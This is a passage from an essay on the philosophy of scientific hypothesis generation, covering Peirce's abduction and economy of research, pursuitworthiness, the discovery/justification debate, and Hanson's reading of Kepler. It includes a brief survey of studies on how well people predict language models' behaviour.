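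The result gives much less support to the argument about trillions of hypotheses. The subject had only two possible answers, and the weights pressing on his finger really did differ. Forty yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one candidate in a trillion. Someone who answered each question correctly three times in five would get all forty right about once in 750 million attempts, which is some 1,500 times better than chance but still hopeless. To succeed once in about a dozen attempts, they would need to answer each question correctly 94 per cent of the time. If scientists really do guess as well as Peirce thought, they must have much more to go on than clues this faint.

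### Does the success need an instinct?

Some philosophers would deny that guessing has any proper place in science. Lesher, in *On the Role of Guesswork in Science*, counts Plato and Norwood Russell Hanson among them, and Aristotle, Whewell and Karl Popper among those who accept guessing. But one can accept that scientists guess and still doubt that they have a special gift for it.

The claim about a dozen guesses is open to doubt because nobody keeps a tally of the problems on which people guessed a dozen times and failed. The beriberi research seems to fit the claim, since the investigators in Java worked through only about half a dozen explanations before Grijns proposed a missing nutrient, but that count comes from a problem that was solved. The claim also assumes that the theories scientists settled on are nearly true, which Stanford questions in his argument about unconceived alternatives.

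K. T. Fann objected in 1970 that Peirce's argument is circular, because the hypothesis that the mind has an affinity with nature is itself a product of abduction. Peirce himself warned against begging the question. Bellucci and Pietarinen (2020), in *Peirce on the Justification of Abduction*, accept the circle but deny that it is vicious. On their reading, Peirce first adopted the power of guessing as a hypothesis and then tested it, like any other hypothesis, against the history of science. This is a fair answer to Fann, but the test requires a representative sample of past guesses, and histories of science mostly record the good ones.

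Bellucci and Pietarinen also point out that Peirce distinguished the cause of abduction's validity, which is the way the mind developed, from the reason for trusting it. He called that reason one of despair. No other kind of reasoning yields new ideas, so we must either trust our guesses or give up hope of learning anything new. This gives us a good reason to keep guessing, but no reason to expect the guesses to be good. Van Fraassen's walker is in the same position when she jumps the crevasse without expecting to land safely.

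Background knowledge may account for much of the success in guessing. An essay on the website Read the Sequences measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of remaining hypotheses. If it took 29.3 bits to single out general relativity, Einstein is unlikely to have collected just 29.5. If he had enough evidence to pick out the right equations, he probably had far more than he needed to be confident of them. On this view, a physicist never has to choose among trillions of hypotheses, because earlier evidence has already ruled out explanations involving planets or magic words.

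Peirce agreed in part. In *Guessing* he considers a stranger's puzzling behaviour and asks what belief could have caused it. If we know nothing about the man, any belief that would explain his conduct may be as good a guess as another. If we know he is inclined to extravagant beliefs, we still have to guess, but from a shorter list. Peirce would add that this background knowledge also began as guesses, and that evidence alone could not settle the choice between Newton's law and the others that fitted Kepler's laws. People need some preference among hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well.

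That much of Peirce's argument survives, but the preference need not be inborn. Peirce used "instinct" for both inherited dispositions and habits from early training and tradition, since it is hard to tell them apart. Either way, the preference comes from past dealings with particular kinds of things, and it may fail with others. For example, people got no practice with molecules from getting food, and Peirce doubted that theories about molecules would make much progress. He estimated that if physicists tried such theories haphazardly, they would need about half a century to test each one.

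### Guessing about artificial minds

AI systems are a harder case still. Peirce tied the instinct to physics and to understanding other people, and our ancestors acquired both abilities before AI systems existed. The ability to read people may even mislead us, because chatbots produce the kinds of words that usually reveal a person's intentions, but through a very different process.

However, if learned habits count as instinct, as Peirce allowed, people who work with AI systems could develop a new instinct for them. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from human writing, so knowledge of people should carry over to them to some extent. Researchers have begun to measure how well people predict these systems.

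Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks. For most random pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. They were more likely to revise after seeing a wrong answer than a right one. A small language model could learn to predict the revisions fairly well.

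The researchers then used that small model to stand in for human expectations and compared these with the answers of eight language models. For a user willing to rely on a model whenever success seemed more likely than not, GPT-4, the strongest of the eight, matched expectations best, with a score of 0.57 out of 1. For a user who required 99 per cent confidence, it matched them worst, but the gap was small: it scored 0.379, against 0.392 for the best match, a much weaker model. In one of the striking failures, a model worked out an economic quantity correctly and then got a simple sum wrong, which few people would expect of a human economist. These models are now several generations old, and the study concerned their abilities rather than their inclinations.

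*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) deals more directly with inclinations. In a laboratory experiment, people predicted the choices that AI systems would make in a series of decision problems, and overestimated how closely those choices would resemble human ones. Yet participants who agreed that AI makes similar decisions to humans had errors about 8 per cent smaller than the others. Knowledge of people may therefore be a useful starting point for predicting these systems, though people may often rely on it too much. Participants whom the researchers caught copying text from the experiment's website, presumably to ask a chatbot, had errors about 15 per cent smaller.

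People also seem to judge chatbots too favourably. *Neural Transparency* (2025) asked people to read a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its behaviour, and predict how strongly it would show traits such as empathy. The researchers compared these predictions with a measure of each trait taken from the model's internal activity. For all fifteen traits they could analyse, higher predictions went with higher measurements, so the guesses had some basis. But people underestimated undesirable traits and overestimated desirable ones, the latter by roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. Peirce feared this kind of error. He wrote that we could always trust the guessing instinct if we could distinguish its promptings from "the self-flatteries of personal desire".

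In each of these experiments, the researchers supplied the question or the trait, and the participants only had to estimate the answer. Like the experiment with the scale, these experiments test prediction. They do not measure whether people would think of the right hypothesis unaided, as a researcher must when trying to find out a system's goal.

People might get around the limits of their own instinct by asking the system itself, if it could predict its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether language models can do this. In some versions the researchers gave a model its measured behaviour under other conditions, or the exact evaluation questions. Even with the most help, the models' predictions were less accurate than an average of how other models had behaved. That average had a correlation of only 0.37 with the measured behaviour, where 1 would be perfect. Someone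 guessing about a new model may therefore do better to start from records of similar models than from its own account of itself. But if it behaves in a way that no earlier model has, those records will not lead to the right hypothesis.

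## Deciding which untested hypothesis to pursue

Peirce expected most guesses to be wrong, so he asked in what order to test them. Proposals "inundate us in an overwhelming flood", he wrote in 1903, but testing each one takes time, energy and money. He called the study of how best to use these resources the economy of research, and Rescher (1976), in *Peirce and the Economy of Research*, describes it as central to Peirce's account of scientific method. If one hypothesis takes two or three days to test and another takes a month, Peirce advised trying the quick one first, even if it seems a good deal less likely. Philosophers now call a hypothesis pursuitworthy if it is worth working on, whether or not it is probable. McKaughan, in *From ugly duckling to Swan*, reads Peirce's abduction as a judgment about pursuitworthiness.

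### The price of precision

Peirce first worked out the idea as it applies to measurements. He spent 32 years at the Coast Survey, according to *Abductive Inference and C. S. Peirce* (2021), and much of his work there involved measuring gravity with pendulums. In an 1879 paper, reprinted in *Science and Philosophy*, he asked how to get the most valuable addition to knowledge from a given amount of money, time and energy.

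The answer depends on the probable error of a measurement, r, which is the margin that the actual error is as likely to exceed as not. Reducing r is worth something because uncertainty makes people waste effort. For example, an engineer who is unsure how much weight a bridge must bear will use more steel than necessary. But greater precision requires more observations, and halving the error takes about four times as many. Peirce divided the value of a small improvement in precision by its cost, and called the result the economic urgency of the study:

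urgency = (h/k) × r⁴ / √(a + r²)

Here h reflects the cost of wasted effort, k reflects the cost of observations, and a is the uncertainty that would remain even if this measurement were perfect. Halving the cost of observations doubles the urgency, but doubling the error r multiplies it by between 8 and 16, depending on how r compares with a. Peirce concluded that our ignorance of a question matters far more than the value of the answer or the cost of getting it.

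A researcher should therefore work on the most urgent study first. As that study's error shrinks, so does its urgency. Once it is no more urgent than the next study, the researcher should divide effort between the two to keep their urgency equal. New problems usually come first, because early work on them takes few resources and teaches a lot. Peirce's example was the chemist William Wollaston, who made important discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, whereas a thousand later chemists with elaborate equipment could not match them.

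This model concerns how much data to collect and does not include rival explanations. Fischer's survey of the philosophical debate, *Scientific Promise* (2026), reports that Alisa Bokulich and Matthew Brewer think Peirce's account was about data, not hypotheses or theories. In *The Geodetic & Metrological Roots of C.S. Peirce’s Pragmatism*, Bokulich points out that Peirce's main profession was measuring the earth's gravity. Their claim fits the 1879 formula well, but in a 1901 manuscript Peirce explicitly applied the economy of research to "the process of choosing a hypothesis".

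### Twenty questions

In that manuscript, Peirce requires a hypothesis to be testable and to explain the surprising facts, and then turns to economy. If a test takes few resources, it is worth doing even when the hypothesis is barely admissible, because a refutation leaves fewer possibilities to consider. He says the scholars who deciphered cuneiform benefited from taking up one or two unlikely hypotheses early and quickly refuting them. Reasons for thinking a hypothesis true also count, but he warns against relying on them much. Researchers should also consider how testing a hypothesis will affect the rest of the inquiry, since most hypotheses fail and they will then need another.

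Peirce illustrates this last point with the game of twenty questions. One player thinks of a person or thing that every educated person knows, and the others may ask twenty yes-or-no questions before they guess. If each question halves the remaining possibilities, twenty questions can distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, things, and Peirce thought there were fewer than a million to choose from. A player who asks whether it is Napoleon usually eliminates only one possibility.

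Peirce recommended breaking a hypothesis into its smallest parts and testing them one at a time. He thought physicists could have saved half a century if they had studied light this way, asking first whether a ray is the same all along its length, and then whether it is the same on all sides. He also recommended broad hypotheses, which might explain similar facts elsewhere, and simple ones. If a straight line fails to fit the data, for example, its errors are easier to interpret than those of a complicated curve, so they give a better hint about what to try next.

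Halving the possibilities can also help people find hypotheses they haven't listed. The person with a puddle on the kitchen floor might ask whether the water came from inside or outside the house. Learning that it came from outside could lead them to consider rain under the back door, even if they hadn't thought of rain before. But they must still think of a question that divides the possibilities usefully.

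Peirce also drew up six rules for choosing hypotheses about ancient history:

1. A hypothesis should explain all the related facts, including how false testimony came to exist.
2. Historians should begin by supposing that the main testimonies are true, and give this up only when they have refuted it.
3. Very high objective probabilities may influence the choice, but slight ones and mere impressions of likelihood should not.
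4. Historians should split a hypothesis into parts and test each one separately.
5. If they cannot decide between two hypotheses, they should see whether a wider range of facts favours one of them.
6. They should prefer a hypothesis if testing another one would already do most of the work of testing it.

Peirce applied them to the ancient geographer Strabo's story that Aristotle's papers had lain for generations in a cellar, where damp and insects damaged them. German critics scoffed at the story, but Peirce adopted it on probation because it was natural and ought to be easy to refute if it was false. From the lengths of Aristotle's shorter books, he estimated that a sheet of the manuscript held about seventy lines of the modern edition. If the damage had gone through several layers of a rolled-up manuscript, puzzling passages should occur about seventy lines apart near the ends of books.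 He wrote down this prediction before looking for such passages.

### A worked example

Suppose the person in the kitchen has these estimates:

| Possible cause | Probability | Minutes to check | Probability per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking dishwasher hose | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Blocked fridge drain | 0.3 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Dog's bowl | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| None of these | 0.1 | | |

If they check the most probable cause first, they always spend 10 minutes on the hose. Four times in ten they go on to the drain, and one time in ten they also check the bowl, so the average is 10 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 10.9 minutes. If they go by probability per minute instead, they check the drain, then the bowl, then the hose, and the average is 2 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.7 minutes. Starting with the quickest check, the bowl, gives an average of 8.8 minutes.

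Ordering checks by the ratio of probability to cost, highest first, always gives the lowest expected cost in a case like this. Take two neighbouring checks, with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and costs c₁ and c₂. Swapping them does not affect the cost of any other check. Putting the first check first saves p₁ × c₂ on average, because the person skips the second check whenever the first succeeds, and putting the second first saves p₂ × c₁. The first should therefore come first if p₁/c₁ is greater than p₂/c₂. Repeating this comparison for neighbouring pairs until no swap is needed puts the whole list in order.

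The calculation assumes that the person knows the probabilities, that at most one cause is at work, and that each check is conclusive. Rough probabilities may be good enough, because with the other numbers unchanged, the hose would move ahead of the drain only if the drain's probability were below 0.1. Assuming that checks are conclusive is a more serious problem, because a single experiment rarely settles whether a scientific theory is true.

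### Promise

Scientists often have to decide whether to spend years on a theory that nobody can yet test properly. In 1977 the American philosopher Larry Laudan argued that they judge theories by different standards in the "context of acceptance" and the "context of pursuit". This helps explain why scientists develop new theories, which usually start with less evidence than their established rivals. For example, it was reasonable to investigate the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers while most research still favoured the theory that acid did.

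Laudan proposed accepting the theory that has solved the most significant problems and pursuing the one that is solving new problems fastest. John Dalton's atomic theory faced serious difficulties when he proposed it in the early nineteenth century, and its main rival had a hundred years of support. But Dalton's theory predicted that substances combine in definite proportions, which gave chemists a long series of weights to measure.

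Fischer objects that a new theory has no rate of progress, so this criterion cannot explain why the first scientists took it up. Fischer also argues that the verdict depends on the period over which progress is measured. Particle physicists have found no new fundamental particles since the Higgs boson in 2012, but over a century their record is excellent. Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, adds that past success matters only if it helps predict future success.

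Nyrup's own models are instead based on the possible outcomes of pursuing a hypothesis. In the simplest one, researchers start out undecided about a hypothesis, which may be true or false, and end up accepting it, rejecting it or remaining undecided. Accepting a true hypothesis or rejecting a false one counts as a gain, while accepting a false one or rejecting a true one counts as a loss. The value of pursuing the hypothesis is the average of these gains and losses, weighted by their probabilities.

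Under the model, an improbable hypothesis can be the better one to pursue. Suppose a test is sometimes inconclusive but never wrong. It confirms a true hypothesis 20% of the time and refutes a false one 90% of the time. If either result is worth one unit, a hypothesis with a probability of 0.5 has a value of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, while one with a probability of 0.1 has a value of 0.83. Nyrup uses the model to make sense of Peirce's advice to take up some improbable hypotheses early. But this result depends on valuing both refutations equally, although we learn less from refuting a hypothesis that was already improbable.

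Nyrup leaves costs out of this model because knowledge and money may have no common unit. Dividing the gain by the cost removes the need for one, but it can give absurd results. If two projects would each do more harm than good, with a value of −2, and they cost 1 and 10, the ratios are −2 and −0.2, so the more wasteful project looks better. Nyrup suggests fixing a budget and choosing the set of hypotheses with the highest expected value within it. This also needs no common unit, but it does not determine which of two hypotheses with different costs is more worth pursuing. The kitchen calculation avoids the difficulty only because finding the cause is worth the same whatever the cause is, so only the minutes need adding up.

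Fischer expresses the general idea as expected gain in knowledge minus cost, but grants that it usually can't be calculated. That would require a common unit, a complete list of possible outcomes, and their probabilities. The formula still shows which project to choose when two promise the same gain at different costs, or different gains at the same cost. In other cases, someone has to judge whether the extra knowledge is worth the extra expense.

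Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, try to explain how to make that judgment. In their "virtue-economic" account, an idea's gains and costs depend on the qualities it can be expected to have, such as fitting the evidence, explaining a lot, and being coherent. Competent scientists weigh these qualities against one another, usually without numbers, and their weighing must be consistent with their verdicts on other cases, typically well-known ones. This account avoids the problem of units because it gives up the calculation. But two scientists could meet the consistency requirement and still disagree about a new theory. That is acceptable if each can pursue a different theory, but it gives little help to a funder who can fund only one.

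Ranking hypotheses one at a time may also undervalue an experiment that bears on several questions. *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (Fischer, 2025) argues this from the case of particle colliders. Some experiments are worth doing whatever the result. For example, before physicists found the Higgs boson, they widely agreed that showing it did not exist would also be a major advance.

According to Fischer's survey, Jamie Shaw (2022) examined how well experts judge promise, using studies that compared reviewers' scores for proposals and papers with later success, such as citations. Shaw found that the scores had some predictive value for up to about five years, but not for the long term. He concluded that when research has no practical deadline, all proposals are equally promising and choosing between them is a matter of taste. Fischer replies that basic research has deadlines too. If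 particle physicists don't build a successor to their present collider, young physicists may have no experiments to train on. This shows that delay can do harm, but it does not make long-range predictions any more reliable.

### When the answer is not on the list

Changing the order of the checks in the kitchen example does not reduce the 0.1 chance that they find no cause. If rain caused the puddle, the person will spend all 13 minutes without finding out. Suppose they think of the rain, give it a probability of 0.08, and can check the doorstep in a minute. If they check the doorstep just before the hose, the average time falls from 8.7 to 8.5 minutes and the chance of finding no cause falls from 0.1 to 0.02.

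Ranking can still guide the search for new hypotheses. Nyrup argues that we should judge ways of generating hypotheses by whether the hypotheses they produce are worth pursuing, so a good method should favour ideas that take few resources to test and are informative even if they fail. The American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson asked instead what reasons there could be for suggesting a hypothesis in the first place.

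The astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson ran out of hypotheses to explain a faint, steady noise that their radio antenna picked up at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey in 1964. The noise was like the radiation from an object about 3.5 degrees above absolute zero. It did not increase when they pointed the antenna at New York City. It was the same in every direction and season, which counted against the Milky Way and particles left by a high-altitude nuclear test in 1962 as sources. They taped over the antenna's joints, removed a pair of pigeons and cleaned out the droppings, but the noise hardly fell.

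Most of these checks would have been worth making under Peirce's rules, because they were fairly cheap and Penzias and Wilson needed a quiet antenna for their own measurements anyway. But they had not considered the true explanation. The astronomer Bernard Burke told Penzias by telephone about Robert Dicke's group at Princeton, which was building a receiver to look for radiation left over from a hot early universe. Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had predicted this radiation in 1948, but Penzias and Wilson did not know of their work. The two groups published side by side in 1965. Penzias and Wilson reported the measurement and left the explanation to the Princeton paper.

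## Discovery and justification: Reichenbach, Popper and Hanson

When Hanson began asking in the 1950s what reasons there could be for suggesting a hypothesis, most philosophers of science thought the question belonged to psychology. They appealed to the distinction between the context of discovery and the context of justification, which the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach had named in the 1930s.

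Nyrup traces the distinction to a conference in Prague in 1934, where Reichenbach argued with the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath. Neurath held that when several theories fit the observations equally well, scientists can choose between them only by convention. Reichenbach answered in a note the next year that the choice follows rules of induction, which a machine could in principle apply. He conceded that finding a new theory, like guessing riddles, hardly follows rules at all. At this stage he was only setting discovery aside as outside his argument.

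In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Reichenbach turned the distinction into one between two kinds of study. Psychologists, sociologists and historians describe how scientists actually think. Philosophers build a "rational reconstruction", a chain of justified steps from the scientists' starting point to their conclusion, whether or not anyone thought in those steps. This protected his theory of induction from the objection that physicists often say they chose a theory partly for its beauty. He pointed out that a feeling of harmony may lead a mathematician to the solution of a geometrical problem, but nobody thinks the harmony makes the solution correct.

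Reichenbach thought that something guides scientists to good theories. He said Einstein's theory of gravitation was a great discovery even before astronomers confirmed it, because Einstein saw that the known facts already pointed to it. But in 1944, though he called the analogies that led Erwin Schrödinger to his version of quantum mechanics an excellent guide to discovery, he declined to analyse them further.

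Karl Popper, who also took part in the Prague debates, had published his view in 1934, in the book later translated as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He wrote, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the act of conceiving a theory seemed to him "neither to call for logical analysis nor to be susceptible of it". He thought that how someone comes up with a new idea, whether a musical theme or a scientific theory, may interest psychologists but has no bearing on whether the idea is right. Popper went further than Reichenbach by rejecting induction altogether. He held that facts known beforehand could not support a new theory, and that only attempts to refute it counted.

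### Four claims under one name

Later philosophers often treated the distinction as a single doctrine. Paul Hoyningen-Huene showed in 1987 that it contains several, and Nyrup gives a similar list. Four of them matter here, and the research on beriberi shows that some can be true while others are false.

One claim is that discovery and justification answer different questions. One question is how Grijns came to think of a missing nutrient, and another is whether chickens and people really fall ill for lack of it. This is plainly right, and either question can be answered correctly while the other remains open.

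Another claim is that discovery and justification happen at different times, with scientists first thinking of a hypothesis and then testing it. Grijns's work does not fit this, because he had already ruled out minerals, fats and a poison in rice starch when he proposed the missing nutrient. Those experiments led him to the hypothesis and are also part of the evidence for it.

People can search for hypotheses well or badly, as well as justify them well or badly. Someone who went on looking only for microbes after years of failure would be open to criticism, even if the critic could not name the right answer. So we can't assign discovery to the empirical disciplines and justification to philosophy on the grounds that only justification can be done well or badly.

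The strongest claim is that there is no method of discovery. This claim is about what people and machines can do, so distinguishing discovery from justification cannot establish it. Popper was right that no set of rules guarantees good ideas, but some rules might still make them more likely. Computer programs that derive laws from data are evidence against ruling this out.

### Reasons for a kind of hypothesis

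*The Idea of a Logic of Discovery* (Hanson 1965, reprinted in *What I Do Not Believe, and Other Essays*) begins by quoting Reichenbach and Popper on this point, then disputes their view. Hanson complains that his contemporaries had produced a "Logic of the Finished Research Report". He wanted to show that scientists can have good or bad reasons for suggesting a hypothesis, and that these reasons may differ in type from their reasons for later accepting it. He was not trying to write a manual for making discoveries, which he thought impossible.

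In his papers of the 1950s, Hanson counted analogy, symmetry, simplicity and elegance among the reasons for suggesting a hypothesis. He thought they could make a hypothesis a plausible conjecture but could never establish it by themselves. The philosopher Herbert Feigl objected that reasons for suggesting a hypothesis differ only in degree from reasons for accepting it. He argued that scientists have a few poorly chosen facts at the start of an inquiry and many varied ones at the end, but the facts support the hypothesis in the same way throughout.

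Hanson conceded in 1965 that his earlier distinction was inadequate, because it applied two sets of reasons to the same specific hypothesis. He now contrasted reasons for accepting a particular hypothesis, specified in detail, with reasons for expecting that the successful hypothesis, whatever its details, will be of one kind and not another. His schema of 1960, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints, already has this form:

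1. Someone meets surprising phenomena, p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on.
2. They would not be surprising if a hypothesis of type H held, since they would follow as a matter of course from something like H, which would explain them.
3. So there is good reason to work out a hypothesis of type H.

This is Peirce's schema of 1903 with a type of hypothesis in place of a particular one. Hanson's best example is Newton's law of gravitation. Newton published it in 1687, but Hanson holds that by 1665 Newton could have given good reasons for expecting an inverse-square law, one in which the force falls off with the square of the distance. The force that keeps a planet moving in a circle of radius r, which it completes in time T, must give it an acceleration proportional to r/T². Kepler's third law is that T² is proportional to r³ for the planets, so the acceleration is proportional to r/r³, which is 1/r².

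Someone could follow this argument without knowing what the force was, or whether it also made apples fall, so it supports a kind of hypothesis before anyone has a complete one. It also rules out other kinds, such as those in which the force weakens in simple proportion to distance.

Hanson contrasted this reasoning with the standard "hypothetico-deductive" account, in which scientists start with a hypothesis, deduce what they should observe, and check. He compared two exercises that a logic teacher might set. In one, students deduce a theorem from three given premises. In the other, they are given the theorem and must find three premises from which it follows. The teacher marks both by whether the theorem follows from the premises. Hanson's critics inferred that any difference between the exercises was merely psychological. He answered that reasoning has a direction, even if the logical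 relation between premises and conclusion does not.

A further difference helps his case. Infinitely many sets of premises yield a given theorem, and most of them are useless. A student working backwards from the theorem therefore needs some idea of what kind of premise to look for, unlike someone deducing forwards from given premises.

Hanson thought scientists had worked backwards in this way to Neptune and to the neutrino. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Leverrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet, and observers found Neptune close to it. In 1930 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, because some radioactive atoms seemed to lose more energy than anyone could detect coming out. Hanson's examples of the forward direction were the antiproton, which physicists expected from existing theory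 before they produced it in 1955, and Pluto. Pluto is an odd choice, since the search for it also began from supposed irregularities in the motion of Uranus.

### Kepler and the orbit of Mars

Hanson's main test case, in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), was Johannes Kepler's discovery that Mars moves in an ellipse. Peirce had called Kepler's work "the greatest piece of Retroductive reasoning ever performed" (quoted in Oddly Influenced's *Peirce on Kepler*), using another of his names for abduction. John Stuart Mill thought Kepler had merely described the observed positions compactly, and Peirce, in *Kinds of Reasoning*, attacked him for denying that Kepler had reasoned at all.

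Hanson sided with Peirce. In Hanson's reconstruction, Kepler could not make sense of the planetary positions observed by the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe on the old assumption of circular motion. The positions would follow as a matter of course if the orbit were an ellipse, so Kepler had good reason to take up that hypothesis. Kepler's achievement, on this account, was seeing the positions as parts of one intelligible pattern.

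Kepler's actual route, between about 1601 and 1605, was more roundabout. He began with a circle and found that Mars came closer to the Sun at the sides of its orbit than a circle allowed. He then tried an egg-shaped oval, for which he had a physical explanation. The oval was hard to calculate with, so he approximated it with an ellipse. If half the length of the orbit is 100,000 units, this ellipse lay 858 units inside the circle at the sides. The circle and the ellipse gave errors of about the same size in opposite directions, so the true path had to run midway between them, about 429 units inside the circle.

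Kepler then happened to notice the same figure elsewhere in his calculations. The largest angle at Mars between the lines to the Sun and to the centre of the orbit was 5°18′, and the secant of that angle (1 divided by its cosine) is 1.00429. He wrote that he felt as if he had woken from sleep. The match gave him a rule for the planet's distance from the Sun, but he made a mistake in drawing the curve from that rule and for a time thought it incompatible with an ellipse. He settled on the ellipse when he saw that the two agreed. In his words, there was "no other middle term between a circle and an ellipse save another ellipse" (quoted in Bosworth 1986, *The Revolutionary General*).

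The philosopher Andrew Lugg criticised Hanson's reconstruction in 1985, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that it does not describe Kepler's discovery accurately. In *History, Discovery and Induction* (1989), Lugg prefers Whewell's nineteenth-century account. Whewell counted nineteen hypotheses about the motion of Mars, but treated them as stages of a single inquiry. Each failure told Kepler something about where the right answer lay, and without the earlier results the ellipse would have been an arbitrary choice. Kepler also drew on physics, geometry and views about method as well as on Tycho's data. Lugg notes that Peirce and Hanson both knew the discovery was a long process but still tried to reduce it to one inference.

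This criticism is fair, but it counts more against Hanson's schema than against his idea that scientists have reasons for kinds of hypothesis. Kepler knew that the orbit was narrower than a circle before he knew its exact shape, and this led him to the right family of curves. But the schema does not explain how he then arrived at the ellipse. He first used ellipses to simplify his calculations, and did so for some time before he seriously considered one as the planet's path.

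In 1985 Lugg drew the more sweeping conclusion that philosophers have nothing to add, because the inquiries of historians "provide us with all that we need to understand scientific research". That seems too strong. Investigators working on other problems could also learn from the direction of an error, and a history of Kepler's work alone would not show how far that strategy carries over.

### Objections to Hanson's theory

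Philosophers have also criticised Hanson's schema on logical grounds. One complaint, which Harman made in 1965 and Frankfurt had already made about Peirce's schema, is that it admits too many hypotheses. In *Scientific Discovery and Maxwell's Kinetic Theory*, Achinstein (1987) gives the example of being happy about some news he has just received. Winning the Nobel Prize in literature would explain his happiness, but his happiness is no reason to suspect that he has won it. Hanson did require an explanation to provide a pattern that makes sense of the phenomena, and not to rest on the very feature it should explain, as when someone explains the green colour of chlorine by green atoms. These conditions exclude empty hypotheses but not crazy ones. Achinstein would also require a hypothesis to have some support from background knowledge before its power to explain counts in favour of its truth.

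Others object that the schema can be used to assess ideas but not to produce them, because type H already appears in the second line, as A does in Peirce's version. Hanson more or less accepted this. In 1959 the philosopher Donald Schön pointed out that Hanson had mixed up the reasons for suggesting a hypothesis with the process of formulating it, and Hanson then said that he meant only the reasons.

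According to Nyrup, Robert McLaughlin offered a better reply in 1982. Considerations such as analogy and symmetry can guide the search for a hypothesis as well as support one that someone already has. A physicist who knows that the force must follow an inverse-square law will not waste time inventing other kinds of law. The schema does not explain where type H comes from, but once someone has the type, it narrows the search to hypotheses of that type.

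Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher of science, argued in 1967 that Hanson's reasons belong to justification after all. Nyrup reports that he separated thinking of a hypothesis, judging whether it is plausible, and testing it. He identified plausibility with prior probability, the probability a hypothesis has before the test. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, two rival hypotheses compare after a test E as follows:

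P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

Suppose the result was ten times as likely if H₁ is true as if H₂ is true, but H₁ was initially one-fiftieth as probable as H₂. Then H₂ is still five times as probable as H₁. So if analogy and simplicity affect the prior probabilities, they affect what scientists should believe as well as which hypotheses they should try.

Salmon's account explains well how there can be reasons for a kind of hypothesis, although he did not present it that way. The probability of a kind is the probability that one of its members is true, including members that nobody has thought of. An investigator could judge it probable that some unseen body disturbs Uranus before proposing any particular body. But the account leaves out reasons for pursuing a hypothesis that do not make it more probable, such as that testing it would take little time or money.

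Achinstein's study of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell shows how important such reasons can be. In 1860 Maxwell developed a theory of gases as collections of tiny moving particles. Facts about heat, and the success of Newton's mechanics elsewhere, gave him some reason to believe that the particles existed and obeyed Newton's laws. He also assumed that they were spherical, moved in straight lines and exerted forces only on contact, and that the components of their velocities in different directions were independent. Achinstein thinks Maxwell had no reason to believe any of these assumptions. In his second paper on the theory, Maxwell dropped the assumptions that the particles were spherical, that they exerted forces only on contact, and that their velocity components were independent.

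Achinstein denies that the assumptions were more probable because they were simple, as someone following Salmon might argue. The equation of a straight line is simpler than that of an ellipse, but this does not make a stranger's evening walk more likely to be straight. Maxwell's initial theory entailed that the particles had some shape and exerted some force, which raised the questions of what shape and what force. His assumptions were worth considering because they answered these questions in a general and mathematically simple way and allowed him to calculate further results, such as the pressure of a gas.

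Achinstein presents this as a partial defence of the hypothetico-deductive account, since Maxwell did not infer these assumptions from anything. It also vindicates Hanson's original claim that reasons for suggesting a hypothesis can differ in type from reasons for accepting it. And it describes part of a method, since an investigator can take a theory, list the questions it raises but does not answer, and propose answers that are easy to work with. This produces new hypotheses, but only within the limits of the starting theory.

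### Why philosophers abandoned the logic of discovery

In 1980 Larry Laudan asked why philosophers had given up the search for a logic of discovery, which Bacon, Descartes and Newton had pursued. He argued that earlier philosophers had wanted such a logic mainly to justify claims, since on the older, "generative" view the right method also proves what it produces. On the later, "consequentialist" view, scientists judge a claim by comparing its consequences with observation, regardless of its origin. Philosophers who adopted the later view therefore no longer needed a method of discovery to justify claims.

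Historians have since found the change less sharp. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, authors put forward consequentialist ideas throughout the eighteenth century. Laudan's answer may still explain why philosophers lost interest, but it does not show that they were right to. A consequentialist also needs good hypotheses to test, because the best of a bad lot can beat all its rivals. Laudan doubted that any method reliably generates probable hypotheses, and, like Salmon, he thought that Hanson had not explained how people generate hypotheses. He took Hanson's reasons to be reasons for pursuing a hypothesis.

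Thomas Nickles argued in the 1980s that scientists still use generative justification, in which they support a claim by showing how someone could have derived it from what was already known. The derivation need not follow the discoverer's route, and scientists usually construct it afterwards. The argument from Kepler's third law to the inverse-square law is an example, whether or not Newton reasoned that way in 1665. Nickles accepted Reichenbach's point that a reconstruction may differ from the actual thinking, but he used it to argue that showing how a claim could have been discovered can help justify it.

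Such a derivation, if its premises are true, excludes even rivals that nobody has listed, whereas a successful test favours a hypothesis only over those listed rivals that predicted something else. This would answer van Fraassen's worry about bad lots, but the premises may be false. After Neptune, Leverrier tried to explain a small irregularity in Mercury's motion in the same way, and in 1859 he proposed unseen matter closer to the Sun. Astronomers called the supposed planet Vulcan, and many observers reported seeing it, but it does not exist. Leverrier had taken Newton's law of gravitation as a premise, and the irregularity remained unexplained until Einstein replaced that law in 1915.

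## Generating hypotheses by machine search: DENDRAL, BACON and Adam

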